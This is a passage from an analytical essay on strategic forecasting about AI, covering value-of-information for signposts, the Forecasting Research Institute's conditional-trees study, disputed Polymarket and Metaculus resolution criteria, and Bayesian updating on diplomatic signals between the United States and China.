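A team can think of hundreds of possible signposts but has time to follow only a few. It can choose among them by their value of information, which measures how much the team should expect the answer to one question to change its forecast of another. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the measure and a study in which the Forecasting Research Institute used it to rank questions about the danger from AI.

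Call the outcome that matters U and the possible signpost c. The forecaster supplies the probability of U, the probability of c, and the conditional forecasts of U if c happens and if it does not. The measure compares each conditional forecast q with the present forecast p using a standard formula, the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This is zero if q equals p and grows as they move apart. The value of information is the average of the two divergences, weighted by how likely each answer is:

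VOI = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U))

A spectacular event that almost certainly won't happen therefore gets a low value, as does a likely event that would change little.

The most valuable thing a forecaster could learn is whether U itself will happen. Learning this is worth −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is small for a forecaster who is already nearly certain. To compare people with very different starting points, McCaslin and colleagues divide each question's value by this maximum. The resulting percentage can be read as the share of the uncertainty about U that the question is expected to remove.

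The best signpost depends on what the team wants to know. In the invented example, the channel would remove 13% of the uncertainty about whether there will be a negotiated slowdown, while the stall in AI progress would remove only 2%. With the more cautious likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.7, the channel would remove only 0.7%. For a team that cares about all five scenarios, the stall is the better signpost, because it would remove 13% of the uncertainty across them and the channel would remove 3%.

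These values depend entirely on what the forecaster believes. Thinking through a signpost can also change the forecast it was meant to inform. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* gives the example of an expert who says 10% for an outcome, then considers how likely it would be if a related event did or did not happen. The weighted average of those two forecasts is 13%. The essay treats this mismatch as useful information because it means considering the event changed the expert's mind.

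### What 24 interviews produced

Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute's researchers interviewed 21 experts, most of whom worked on the dangers of AI, and three superforecasters. They asked each person for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as the world's population falling below 5,000. Then they asked for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly raise that probability. The interviews lasted about an hour and usually followed a series of increasingly dangerous events through three dates before 2100. The researchers began with 2030, 2050 and 2070, but soon let people propose their own dates, because the original ones did not suit those who expected rapid progress in AI. The answers formed a conditional tree, a simple Bayesian network in which each event changes the probability of what follows. The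 researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

The interviewers and several colleagues then turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters (one without the official title but with a comparable record) spent about a minute judging each question, and the researchers picked a smaller set for ratings that took about 20 minutes each. The researchers could then compare 13 questions from the interviews with ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Only seven of the eight rated most of the site questions.

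| Question | Origin | Share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual, by 2050 | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems shut many people out of their assets, elections or free movement, by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
| OpenAI announces that it has solved the core problems of controlling superintelligence, by mid-2027 | Forecasting sites | 0.28% |
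| A machine passes the Turing test in a long-running bet, by 2029 | Forecasting sites | 0.27% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than every site question. Among questions resolving by 2030, interview questions were on average nine times as informative as site questions, a gap unlikely to arise by chance (p = .025). Among later questions, they were on average eleven times as informative, but the evidence was too weak to rule out chance (p = .10).

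The comparison favours the interviews, as McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge. They had set out to write questions that would change forecasts, while people on forecasting sites choose questions for many other reasons. The average also depends heavily on one question, about AI systems shutting people out, which supplies about two fifths of the combined score of the seven interview questions for 2030. One enthusiastic rater, out of seven or eight, raised that question's score a lot.

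The best question is expected to remove only about 6% of the uncertainty, and it won't resolve until 2050. That is a problem for a method that relies on near-term signposts. Eleven concerned experts rated some of the questions. They expected those resolving in 2050 or 2070, which concern events too far off for anyone to forecast well, to remove 5.9% of their uncertainty on average, compared with 0.63% for those resolving by 2030.

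The two groups also disagreed about what counts as good evidence. The experts' highest-scoring question was whether the world in 2070 would still lack a highly capable AI system that reliably does what people want. It scored 14.7% of the maximum among the experts and 0.37% among the superforecasters. On average, the experts put the chance of extinction at 16.8% and the superforecasters at 0.25%, so the study cannot separate the effects of expertise from those of already being worried. Only four to six experts rated each question. The quick first round may also have discarded good questions. The researchers kept one randomly chosen low scorer as a check, and it was the experts' second most informative question for 2030.

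A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary raised a more basic problem. The experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if AI systems shut people out of public life as if they did not. The reader objected that such an event might frighten governments into acting, which would make extinction less likely. The researchers replied that the sample was tiny and that this particular event might not provoke much of a response. In their adversarial collaboration, a separate project with many of the same people, the concerned group expected warning events that killed many people to lower the risk. Zlotnick had met the same difficulty with Kennedy's public warning over Cuba.

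Conditional forecasts are also hard to make. The superforecasters' first answers often broke the laws of probability, for example by giving extinction together with the signpost a higher probability than extinction alone. The survey software caught these errors and prompted corrections, but it could not check the quality of the corrected answers. McCaslin and colleagues say there is little evidence that people accurately forecast conditional events or events decades away. They also found the process expensive and suggest asking for fewer events per interview and writing only one or two questions from each.

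### Services that keep watch

In 1973 Henry Kissinger, then the US secretary of state, said that policymaking meant placing "complicated bets about the future" and that it would help to know the odds. Lawfare's *Foreign Relations & International Law*, which cites the remark, described the US government's forecasting as still underdeveloped after the coronavirus pandemic. Officials relied mainly on written expert analysis, scenario exercises and war games. A few organisations now estimate some of these odds every week.

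Sentinel, a small team that watches for large-scale catastrophes, comes closest to linking horizon scanning with forecasts. It says it processes millions of news items a week, and one of its briefs ranged from American tariffs to hunger in Gaza and the spread of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease. Its forecasters then estimate the probability that events will happen by set dates. In a roundup from early March 2026, as war spread in the Middle East, they gave a 42% chance that the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, would seize or sink at least one ship before May, with a range from 20% to 68%. Sentinel also reported in that roundup that most of the forecasters had moved above 95% on another question after Israel said it might reopen its airspace only gradually.

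Such a service finds news, asks a precise question about it and revises the answer as events unfold. To work out what the shipping forecast means for a strategic outcome, a reader still has to supply the scenarios and likelihoods. Sentinel's questions are clear enough to score, but the team does not appear to have published a scored record, so its accuracy is hard to compare with that of a site such as Metaculus.

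The RAND Forecasting Initiative inherited CSET's experiment, Foretell, which became a site called INFER and later moved to RAND. Its crowd answers short questions chosen to inform larger policy ones. *The promise of conditional forecasting* lists the initiative among the groups working on better ways to draw out and compare experts' views. In 2020 Page and colleagues planned to test Foretell's crowd against subject experts. That test would have measured the crowd's accuracy, but not whether its forecasts pointed to the right scenario.

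In 2020, the British government opened an internal forecasting tournament, Cosmic Bazaar, to its officials. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* links it to the tournaments in which Tetlock identified superforecasters. Because Cosmic Bazaar is internal, outsiders cannot easily score its forecasts or find out whether they changed any decisions.

### Does it beat plain forecasting?

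Supporters of practised judgement can point to hundreds of scored tournament questions. The main publications on the combined method offer nothing comparable. *A Better Crystal Ball* makes an argument, and *Future Indices* demonstrates a technique. *Conditional Trees* tests whether its questions would change people's minds, not whether people who use them forecast better. The Forecasting Research Institute has also tried conditional trees on baseball games, which resolve quickly, but *Conditional Trees* does not report the results.

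Scenario planners have begun to run controlled experiments. In *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) say they ran three experiments related to scenario planning and would report the findings in two further papers. Even a clear benefit from scenarios would not show whether adding priors, likelihoods and signposts improves on asking good forecasters directly.

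Other critics think the combination fails in principle. In 2021 the forecasting journal *Foresight* published six commentaries on Scoblic and Tetlock's proposal, and several doubted that anyone could join the two methods when uncertainty is deep. In their view, people can put numbers on risk but perhaps not on uncertainty of that kind. Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) replied in *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* that they still favoured combining the methods. The short-term questions meet part of the objection, because anyone can score the answers. The objection still applies to the step from those answers to a scenario decades away. CSET's team had real forecasts to work with and declined to put a number on that step.

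A controlled test of the short-term part would take fairly few resources. Organisers could randomly assign forecasters to two groups, have one group build a scenario map, and ask both for probabilities on the same signposts over the following year. They could then compute Brier scores for the map's implied forecasts, such as 37.5% for the channel. If these scored worse than the forecasts from the group without a map, the extra work of building one would be hard to justify.

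A good score would still leave the most important part of the map untested. Another team might also give the channel a 37.5% chance of opening, but think it slightly less likely to open if a slowdown is coming than if one isn't, because bitter rivals most need a way to prevent accidents. If the channel opened, both teams would get the same score, but one would raise its forecast of a slowdown and the other would lower it.

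## Whether a loosely worded strategic question can be forecast at all

In March 1951 a joint estimate by the American intelligence agencies called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board that had agreed the wording, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The planner was startled, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds.

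Kent then put the same question to the rest of the board. He recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that each member had somewhat different odds in mind, from about 20% to 80%. They had worked on the text together without noticing that they disagreed about whether an attack was likely.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a chart to fix the meaning of such phrases. "Almost certain" would mean about 93%, give or take 6 points, and "probable" about 75%, give or take 12. They reserved "possible", without any adjective, for events whose odds nobody could estimate. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the poets, thought that writing about uncertain matters could convey only a general idea, and that many readers would not notice the precision anyway. Kent gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary. A later survey in the CIA's *Def of Estimative Expressions* suggests that the problem continued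 after him. The most common reading of "serious possibility" was 60% among analysts and 70% among policy readers, but only about half of each group came within ten points of their group's most common reading.

Forecasting sites avoid this confusion by using numbers, but the event can still be ambiguous. The 1951 estimate's title referred to an "invasion" and its key judgement to an "attack", so two board members who both meant 65% might still have disagreed about whether a large raid across the Hungarian border would count.

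Strict forecasters hold that an event without resolution criteria has no probability to update. If nobody can tell which possible futures contain the event, forecasters cannot estimate the share that do, put a likelihood into Bayes' rule or score the forecast. Scoblic and Tetlock's clairvoyance test excludes such questions for this reason.

Many practitioners reply that wording a question exactly often turns it into a different, less important one. Suppose a minister wants to know whether a rival is about to gain a dangerous lead. A version precise enough for a stranger to settle may be about the number of months between two scores on a mathematics test. The forecasters then study the test, so the minister learns little about the danger.

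Both complaints are fair, but they don't rule out forecasting a loosely worded question. Such a question usually has a few plausible readings, and a forecaster can treat the choice between them as one more uncertainty.

### Doubt about the world and doubt about the wording

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will make a deal that really slows AI training by a set date. A forecasting site has a question on whether they will reach "an agreement to limit AI development". If the deal happens, the forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that the site's judges will answer "yes", since the deal might be informal or partly secret. Without such a deal, there is still a 3% chance that they will answer "yes", perhaps because of a grand but empty communiqué. The forecast for the site's question is

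0.40 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.03 = 0.298

or about 30%. Now the judges announce that only a signed and binding text will count, and the 70% falls to 45%. The forecast drops to 20%, though nothing has changed between the two governments. An onlooker who missed the announcement and still assumed 70% would conclude that the chance of a deal had fallen from 40% to 25%.

Doubt about the wording also reduces how much ordinary news moves the forecast. Suppose talks on verification open, with the likelihood ratio of 3 used earlier. The chance of a deal rises from 40% to 67%, but under the original rules the forecast for the site's question rises only from 30% to 48%, equivalent to a ratio of about 2.1. Even someone certain that a deal was coming could not go above 70%. A forecast that looks cautious may therefore come from someone who is confident about what will happen but unsure how the judges will rule.

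A forecaster who correctly expected a deal can also get a bad score, because the site may answer "no" even though a real deal happened. When the site answers "no", the chance that a real deal happened is 17% under the original rules and 27% under the stricter ones.

A published crowd forecast gives only the 30%. A forecaster who also records the other three numbers can tell later which of them changed.

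### Disputed contracts on Venezuela and Iran

The two doubts are easy to see on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events and the price of a "yes" contract serves as a probability. On 3 January 2026, American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. Someone who had bet that he would be out by the end of the month made more than $400,000, according to Fortune (2026). People who had bet that the United States would invade Venezuela also expected to be paid.

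Polymarket did not count the U.S. raid on Venezuela as an invasion. Its contract, reproduced on Accrue's *Will the U.S. invade Venezuela by...?*, required a "military offensive intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". The raid killed 75 people, and Donald Trump said afterwards that the United States would "run" the country. Quartz reported that Polymarket ruled Trump's remark insufficient to meet the contract's terms. The company called the raid a "snatch-and-extract mission" in a passage of the ruling quoted in Newser's *Betting Market*.

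The price rose briefly after the raid, then fell below 5% when Polymarket declined to pay, according to Webull. The bettors already knew what the soldiers had done, so the fall was almost entirely a response to learning how the company interpreted its own rule.

Straight Arrow News' *What's an invasion?* describes how the ruling angered many bettors, but it fits the text reasonably well, because the troops took a man and left without holding any land. The contract for 31 January eventually settled at zero. An official who had followed it to learn whether Washington would use force against Venezuela's government would have read a "no" in the month that it did. The rules also looked more exact than they were. They fixed who held which land as of noon on 6 September 2025, but made the answer depend on what the offensive was "intended" to achieve.

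A much larger dispute followed in June over whether the United States and Iran would reach a permanent peace deal. The two sides announced an agreement with the words "immediate and permanent termination of military operations". But the agreement reopened the Strait of Hormuz for only 60 days, and nobody had yet signed a formal document, according to the Daily Tribune's *Crypto bettors divided over U.S.-Iran peace agreement* (2026). Bettors had staked more than $345 million, and the payout depended on whether an interim agreement could count as a "permanent" one (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*).

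Polymarket sends such disputes to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA, where holders with more coins have more votes. The result was "yes". NEWSru.co.il's *Меморандум о прекращении огня между США и Ираном вызвал конфликт*, a Russian-language report, gives the losers' objections. The memorandum committed both sides to 60 days of talks on a final agreement, which implies that the memorandum itself was not final. The formal signing came on 17 June, two days after the deadline of one of the main contracts. By one loser's count, seven large holders controlled more than half the votes, and at least three accounts that had bet on "yes" also voted for it, which the rules allowed.

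While the dispute was open, the price was a forecast of that vote and gave little evidence of the chance of peace. Past cases give a forecaster conflicting evidence of how strictly Polymarket reads its rules. In April, Trump announced an indefinite extension of a ceasefire with Iran. Pakistan, the mediator, confirmed it, the UN secretary-general welcomed it, and the major news agencies reported it. Yet a contract on whether the ceasefire would be extended traded below 1%, according to Minfin's *Спір на $77млн* (2026), a Ukrainian report. The contract's rules required confirmation from both sides or an overwhelming consensus in the media, and holders of "yes" relied on Pakistan's statement in place of Iran's.

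An AI agreement could easily lead to the same argument. Two governments might announce "limits on the largest training runs" and leave the size of the limits and how to check compliance to later talks.

### A date for "weakly general" AI

Strategic AI questions stay open for much longer than these contracts, so the wording can age. In January 2020 Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked the Metaculus crowd for the date of a system that could do a broad range of intellectual tasks. An early version of the page, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, used a grander name for the system and set four tests, which a single system must pass:

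- pass a Turing test, in which judges converse by text with a person and a machine, at the standard of the silver medal in a contest called the Loebner Prize;
- score at least 90% on a set of Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader must use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to;
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, using images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
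- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours of play.

On 31 August 2025, the Metaculus crowd's median date was 19 April 2027. By late July 2026, it had moved 16 months later, to 23 August 2028. AI systems improved over that period, for instance on the long software tasks described earlier.

The median moved later partly because time had passed without a "yes". The August 2025 forecast gave a 25% chance to dates before 9 January 2026. Once that day had passed, forecasters following Bayes' rule had to spread the 25% over later dates, which alone would move the median well past April 2027. Applying the same reasoning to late July 2026, with interpolation between the published quartiles, gives a median around the middle of 2029. The actual median was almost a year earlier. So forecasters may well have become more optimistic about AI while their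 median date moved later, though some of the difference could come from people who never revised their forecasts.

The criteria help explain why capability could rise for so long without the question resolving "yes". The Loebner contest last ran in 2019, so somebody would have to recreate it. Judges could probably identify a commercial chatbot because it would refuse dangerous requests or know too much, and companies have little reason to build one that hides its abilities. Developers rarely publish everything in their training data, so few could show that it contained fewer than ten SAT exams. Perhaps a system could pass all four tests, but nobody will bother to build or certify it.

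People who follow the question disagree about which test is keeping it from resolving. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, an essay on an early OpenAI system for operating a computer, describes the question as resolved "in spirit" and identifies the Atari game as the only remaining obstacle. Others think the Turing test is much harder, because a judge can keep probing any weakness. Forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) at one point expected an AI to learn the game in under 30 minutes by January 2026, which suggests they did not see it as a lasting obstacle.

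A second Metaculus question, on the first "general" AI system, has harder tests, including one in robotics. It offers a rough check on whether the crowd had simply come to expect slower progress. If so, the medians on both questions should have moved later.

| Date of forecast | Median for "weakly general" AI | Median for "general" AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
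| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

On Metaculus, the easier question's median moved eight months later between October 2025 and June 2026, while the harder one's moved four months earlier. This counts against slower AI progress as the explanation for the later date. The shifts could reflect either a problem with the easier question's criteria or the passage of time, which matters more for a date two years away than for one seven years away.

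According to Metaculus, both medians had moved to much earlier dates by 26 October 2026. The two questions have different rules, so such a large shift in both is more likely to reflect news about AI than a new interpretation of either set of rules.

The lower quartile of the October forecast for "weakly general" AI was 23 September 2026, so the crowd gave at least a 25% chance to dates that had already passed. Old forecasts may account for some of this, but giving past dates some probability is not necessarily a mistake. Under the rules, the answer is the date on which someone first publicly described the qualifying system, even if the judges only decide later that it qualifies. A forecaster can therefore reasonably think that such a system already exists but nobody has yet established that it qualifies. All of the probability on past dates reflects uncertainty about what has already happened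 and how the judges will interpret it.

Dropping the criteria would not help much, because two people could examine the same model and still disagree about whether it qualifies. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met that definition. The researcher Ajeya Cotra rejected the claim in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence and called for clearer milestones.

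People can also forecast whether a question's criteria will match its name. A user of the betting site Manifold opened a market called *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, which resolves "no" if the user considers the system that settles Metaculus's harder question general enough to call AGI. The market put the chance of "yes" at 76%, but this number means little because the market was tiny and one person's judgment will settle it. The idea is still good, because it gives a separate figure for doubt about the wording.

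### Who is ahead, the United States or China?

"The United States leads China in AI" sounds like a simple claim to track. Suppose a team wants the probability that it will be true at the end of 2028. It could measure the lead in at least three ways:

- model lag, the number of months between the first American model to reach a given test score and the first Chinese model to match it;
- computing power, the total capacity of the AI chips each country has;
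- deployment, how widely people and firms use AI.

Each measure still requires choices. The lag depends on whether the team counts models that companies use internally but have not released. For computing power, the team must decide which country to credit with a data centre that an American company runs in the Gulf, or with chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia. For deployment, the choice of measure can even change which country leads. If 30% of Americans and 20% of Chinese used AI every week, the United States would lead by share, but China, with about four times the population, would have well over twice as many users.

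The choice of measure also determines which news matters. In the table, the team starts at 60% on every measure and then learns one piece of news. The likelihood ratios are invented. Each is the probability of the news if the United States will lead on that measure, divided by the probability of the news if it won't.

| News | Model lag | Computing power | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A free Chinese model matches the best American one | 0.25, to 27% | 1, stays at 60% | 0.67, to 50% |
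| Washington closes a gap in its chip export limits | 1.3, to 66% | 2, to 75% | 1, stays at 60% |

The Chinese model is strong evidence against the claim on one measure and irrelevant on another. After reading about it, one analyst could lower their forecast by 33 points and another could leave theirs unchanged, and both could be following Bayes' rule. They would disagree about what "leads" means, though they would appear to disagree about the evidence. The gap between Trump's figure for the American lead and the Metaculus crowd's may partly reflect a similar difference in definition.

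An official can often choose how to measure a lead in AI by asking why the lead matters. Someone worried about a secret breakthrough should care most about the models inside the laboratories. Someone worried about economic power should care more about deployment, and a two-month lead on a mathematics test might hardly matter to them. If nobody can name a decision that depends on the answer, the team has no good reason to prefer any of the three measures.

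### Several exact questions for one loose one

One way to keep the original question is to forecast a bundle of exact ones. The team might give the United States a 45% chance of leading on models, 90% on computing power and 30% on deployment. It then assigns each measure a weight, the probability that this is the right reading of "leads". With weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, the forecast for the loose claim is

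0.6 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.57

or 57%. A military planner who put 70% of the weight on computing power, 20% on models and 10% on deployment would get 75%. An economist who put 60% on deployment, 30% on computing power and 10% on models would get about 50%. The three people agree on every exact question, so more news about chips or models would not settle their argument.

Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, expects AI to match human abilities much sooner than Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, does. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between them is how far they trust benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, as a measure of progress. In a survey of forecasts for 2025, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as well as those who expected it later. Scoring benchmark forecasts would therefore do little to show who is right about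 the loosely worded question of when AI will match human abilities.

The team should fix both its weights and its likelihoods before the news arrives. Otherwise, an analyst who wants to report an American lead can give more weight to models one year and to computing power the next.

A team may prefer a rule, such as counting the United States as leading if it is ahead on at least two of the three measures. This gives a definite answer, but the forecaster then has to know how the measures are correlated. If they are independent, the three probabilities above give a 57% chance of leading on at least two. If the country leads on deployment only if it also leads on models, and on models only if it also leads on computing power, the chance is 45%.

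The questions in such a bundle are parts of what the claim means, whereas the indicators in the conditional trees of McCaslin and colleagues are evidence about a separate outcome. Teams can confuse the two, because evidence is often easier to find on a forecasting site. In June 2026, for example, the Metaculus crowd gave a 90% chance that a Chinese firm would make a large order of Chinese AI chips before 2027. Even if the question is worded exactly, an order of chips is not a lead in computing power, and it would not be strong evidence of one either. If the 90% is right, seeing the order could lower a 60% forecast of an American lead to no less than 56%, and only the absence of an order could change the forecast much.

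### Judges and frozen definitions

A panel of judges can settle a loose question without reducing it to a formula. On Metaculus, if people contest whether a system meets the criteria for "weakly general" AI, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice will vote. The harder Metaculus question can be resolved by such a committee's vote, a demonstration, or a credible statement by the developer, according to the copy of the rules on Manifold. The Forecasting Research Institute makes a panel's opinion the event being forecast. In *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, forecasters give the chance that more than half of the institute's panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence exists.

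A panel can reduce random error. If each of three judges has an independent 70% chance of recognising a real AI deal, a majority will recognise it 78% of the time. But judges who share a narrow reading of "agreement" will make the same mistake, and judges chosen by one person are likely to share that person's reading. The panel should include people with known disagreements, and they should work through a few imaginary cases before forecasting. If they split over whether an unsigned pledge would count, the forecasters learn about the ambiguity years before it can make a score unreliable.

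In the vote on the Iran contract, voters could have money on the answer, and the largest holders could outvote everyone else. To avoid these problems, judges of an AI agreement should have no stake in the forecast, have one vote each and publish their reasons. Even then, a forecast for 2035 is partly a forecast of what the judges will think that year. As AI improves, they may raise the standard for calling a system "general", and recording today's opinions can't fully prevent that.

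Freezing a definition on a set date protects against this drift. The Venezuela contract froze its definition of territory, and the "weakly general" question specified SAT exams from about 2015 to 2020. Without such a date, a change in the definition can produce an apparent trend. For instance, a low capability score in the British government's new scenarios means far more capable AI than a low score in the old ones.

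But a fixed definition can also refer to something that no longer exists. Metaculus resolved its question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) as "Ambiguous" about a month after opening it. Forecasters who wanted a similar test could use a question about a long, informed and adversarial Turing test. According to Metaculus, that question's median in October 2025 was May 2029, about 19 months later than the median for the "weakly general" system, which must also pass a Turing test.

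A platform that has to replace an old definition can keep the old question open for a while and ask the same people to forecast both versions on the same day. In the AI deal example, they would answer 30% under the original rules and 20% under the stricter ones. The ten-point difference comes from the wording, so the platform can subtract it before reporting any change in forecasters' views of the two governments.

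## Whether anyone can say how likely the evidence was

Even with a carefully worded question, Bayes' rule requires knowing how probable each piece of evidence was, and nobody has measured that for an event without precedent. The estimate makes a large difference. Suppose a forecaster starts at 20% for a US-China agreement to limit AI training, and then talks on verification open. A sensible person could argue that the talks were 1.5 times as likely with an agreement on the way as without one, which should raise the forecast to 27%, or that they were 5 times as likely, which should raise it to 56%.

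The rule multiplies the prior odds by the ratio, so mistakenly doubling either one produces the same error. But priors are easier to defend. A forecaster can count how often rival powers have agreed to limit weapons, or look at a crowd forecast such as Metaculus's 9% for an agreement before 2029. To defend a ratio in the same way, the forecaster would need to know how often talks like these led to an agreement on AI training and how often they failed, and there are no such agreements to study.

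A scenario map also needs only one set of priors, but a new set of likelihoods for every signal. Forecasters can barely test those likelihoods against events, because only one scenario can come true and they will never learn whether a signal had a 30% chance in the others.

Even the likelihood of the evidence "without one" is hard to judge, because the phrase covers several very different futures. In the earlier five-scenario map, the team gave a negotiated slowdown 10%, open rivalry 50% and a technical plateau 15%. Under the likelihoods it assigned, a year-long stall in AI progress would raise the probability of a slowdown to 16%. Suppose a second team accepts those likelihoods and also gives a slowdown 10%, but gives rivalry 25% and a plateau 40%. The same stall would lower its forecast of a slowdown to 9%, because it thinks a plateau is the more probable explanation. The teams would disagree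 about whether the stall is evidence for or against a slowdown, even though they agree on how likely a stall was in every scenario.

Defenders of calculation can often avoid arguing over the exact ratio by working backwards from a decision. In the earlier budget example, a government that puts the chance of an agreement at 20% should spend everything on defence, but should split the money once that chance passes 27%. The talks raise the chance past 27% if their ratio is above 1.5, and splitting remains the best plan until the ratio reaches 9, which raises the chance to 69%. Two advisers who put the ratio at 2 and at 8 would both split the budget, so they don't need to settle their disagreement.

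### When one signal leads to the next

The opening of an official channel on AI raised the probability of the slowdown scenario from 10% to 21%. If American and Chinese officials then hold further talks, the team uses the same likelihoods again, because it considers the talks roughly as informative as the channel. The slowdown scenario rises to 39% and becomes more likely than open rivalry.

An open channel makes further talks more likely, even between bitter rivals, because it gives officials counterparts to call and unfinished business to discuss. Those likelihoods leave out this effect. If, once the channel is open, further talks have a 95% chance when a slowdown is coming and an 85% chance in every other scenario, the probability of a slowdown rises only to 23%.

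| What the team sees after the channel opens | Slowdown | Open rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further yet | 21% | 40% |
| Talks, counted as independent of the channel | 39% | 28% |
| Talks, allowing for the channel | 23% | 39% |
| No talks, allowing for the channel | 8% | 47% |

The last row shows that a cancelled meeting would be much stronger evidence than a meeting that everyone expected.

*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan 2026) reports that a single White House fact sheet announced an incident channel, a regular dialogue on AI and a November deadline for the next exchange. A forecaster who updated on the fact sheet in September 2026 had already counted most of the evidence a November meeting could provide.

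News coverage adds another kind of dependence. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) gave the same November deadline, also from the White House. Before the leaders met in Shenzhen that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue there (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). If a scanning team gave each of these three articles about one plan a likelihood ratio of 1.2, a 20% forecast would rise to 30%, whereas counting the plan once would raise it to 23%.

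A team can reduce this error by grouping signals that share a cause and asking how probable the whole group is in each scenario. This loses part of the benefit Edwards wanted from his machine, because the expert again has to weigh several items together. But a group of three related events is still much easier to judge than the whole question of war or peace.

### Reports that may be false

So far the forecaster has known that the talks took place, but much evidence about diplomacy is less certain. For example, in a television interview Bessent announced the agreement on keeping humans involved in military AI decisions, according to a Reuters story on AsiaOne. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks mentioned it. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi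 says that AI should always remain under human control, which is close to Bessent's account but doesn't mention the military.

Bayes' rule in its simple form assumes that the forecaster has become certain of the evidence. Trpin describes Jeffrey conditionalization as a common prescription for someone who hasn't. It is named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, and Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* presents it as a generalisation of the simple rule. The forecaster works out the forecast with the evidence true and with it false, then averages the two:

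new P(agreement) = P(agreement | talks) × new P(talks) + P(agreement | no talks) × new P(no talks)

Suppose a newspaper reports, citing unnamed officials, that secret talks on verification have opened. In the running example, the forecast of an agreement should be 43% if talks have opened and 11% if they haven't. If the report leaves the forecaster 70% sure that talks have opened, the new forecast is 0.7 × 43% + 0.3 × 11%, or 33%.

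The 70% has to be the forecaster's belief that talks have opened after reading the report, which is easy to confuse with the newspaper's reliability. Suppose the newspaper would print the story 70% of the time if talks had opened and 30% of the time if they hadn't. The forecaster gave talks a 28% chance beforehand, so the report raises that only to 48%, and the forecast of an agreement becomes 26%. The ordinary rule gives the same answer if the forecaster treats the newspaper story as the evidence, since the story certainly exists. The chance of a story is 54% if an agreement is coming and 38% if not, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.4 for the story, compared with 3 for the talks themselves.

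Both calculations assume that the report matters only because it may reveal talks. If officials leaked the story to build support for an agreement, the leak itself is evidence about whether an agreement will happen. If they leaked it to wreck the talks, even a true report may make an agreement less likely. The forecaster would then have to change the 43% as well as the 70%, and Jeffrey's rule doesn't specify by how much.

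### Pledges that anyone would sign

A forecaster may know what a government did and still learn little from it, because the government chose the act with an audience in mind. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). Under the accord, companies should monitor their most advanced models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of oversight, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

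Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that the American government sincerely intends to restrain dangerous AI development. A sincere government might well sign such an accord as a first step. A government with no such intention would have almost as much reason to sign, because it could point to the accord when people demand laws and would give up very little in return. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. If a sincere government had a 90% chance of signing and an insincere one 80%, the likelihood ratio is about 1.1, and the forecast rises from 20% to 22%.

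Tough statements can be equally weak evidence. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, said international dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance". A government that would refuse any limits would say this, but so might one that hoped to negotiate and first wanted to reassure its supporters.

A signpost is more useful if an insincere government would be reluctant to produce it. Legislation is one candidate. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the accord as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Suppose a sincere government had a 30% chance of backing a strong bill within a year and an insincere one had a 3% chance. Such a bill would raise the forecast from 20% to 71%, while a year without one would lower it to 15%.

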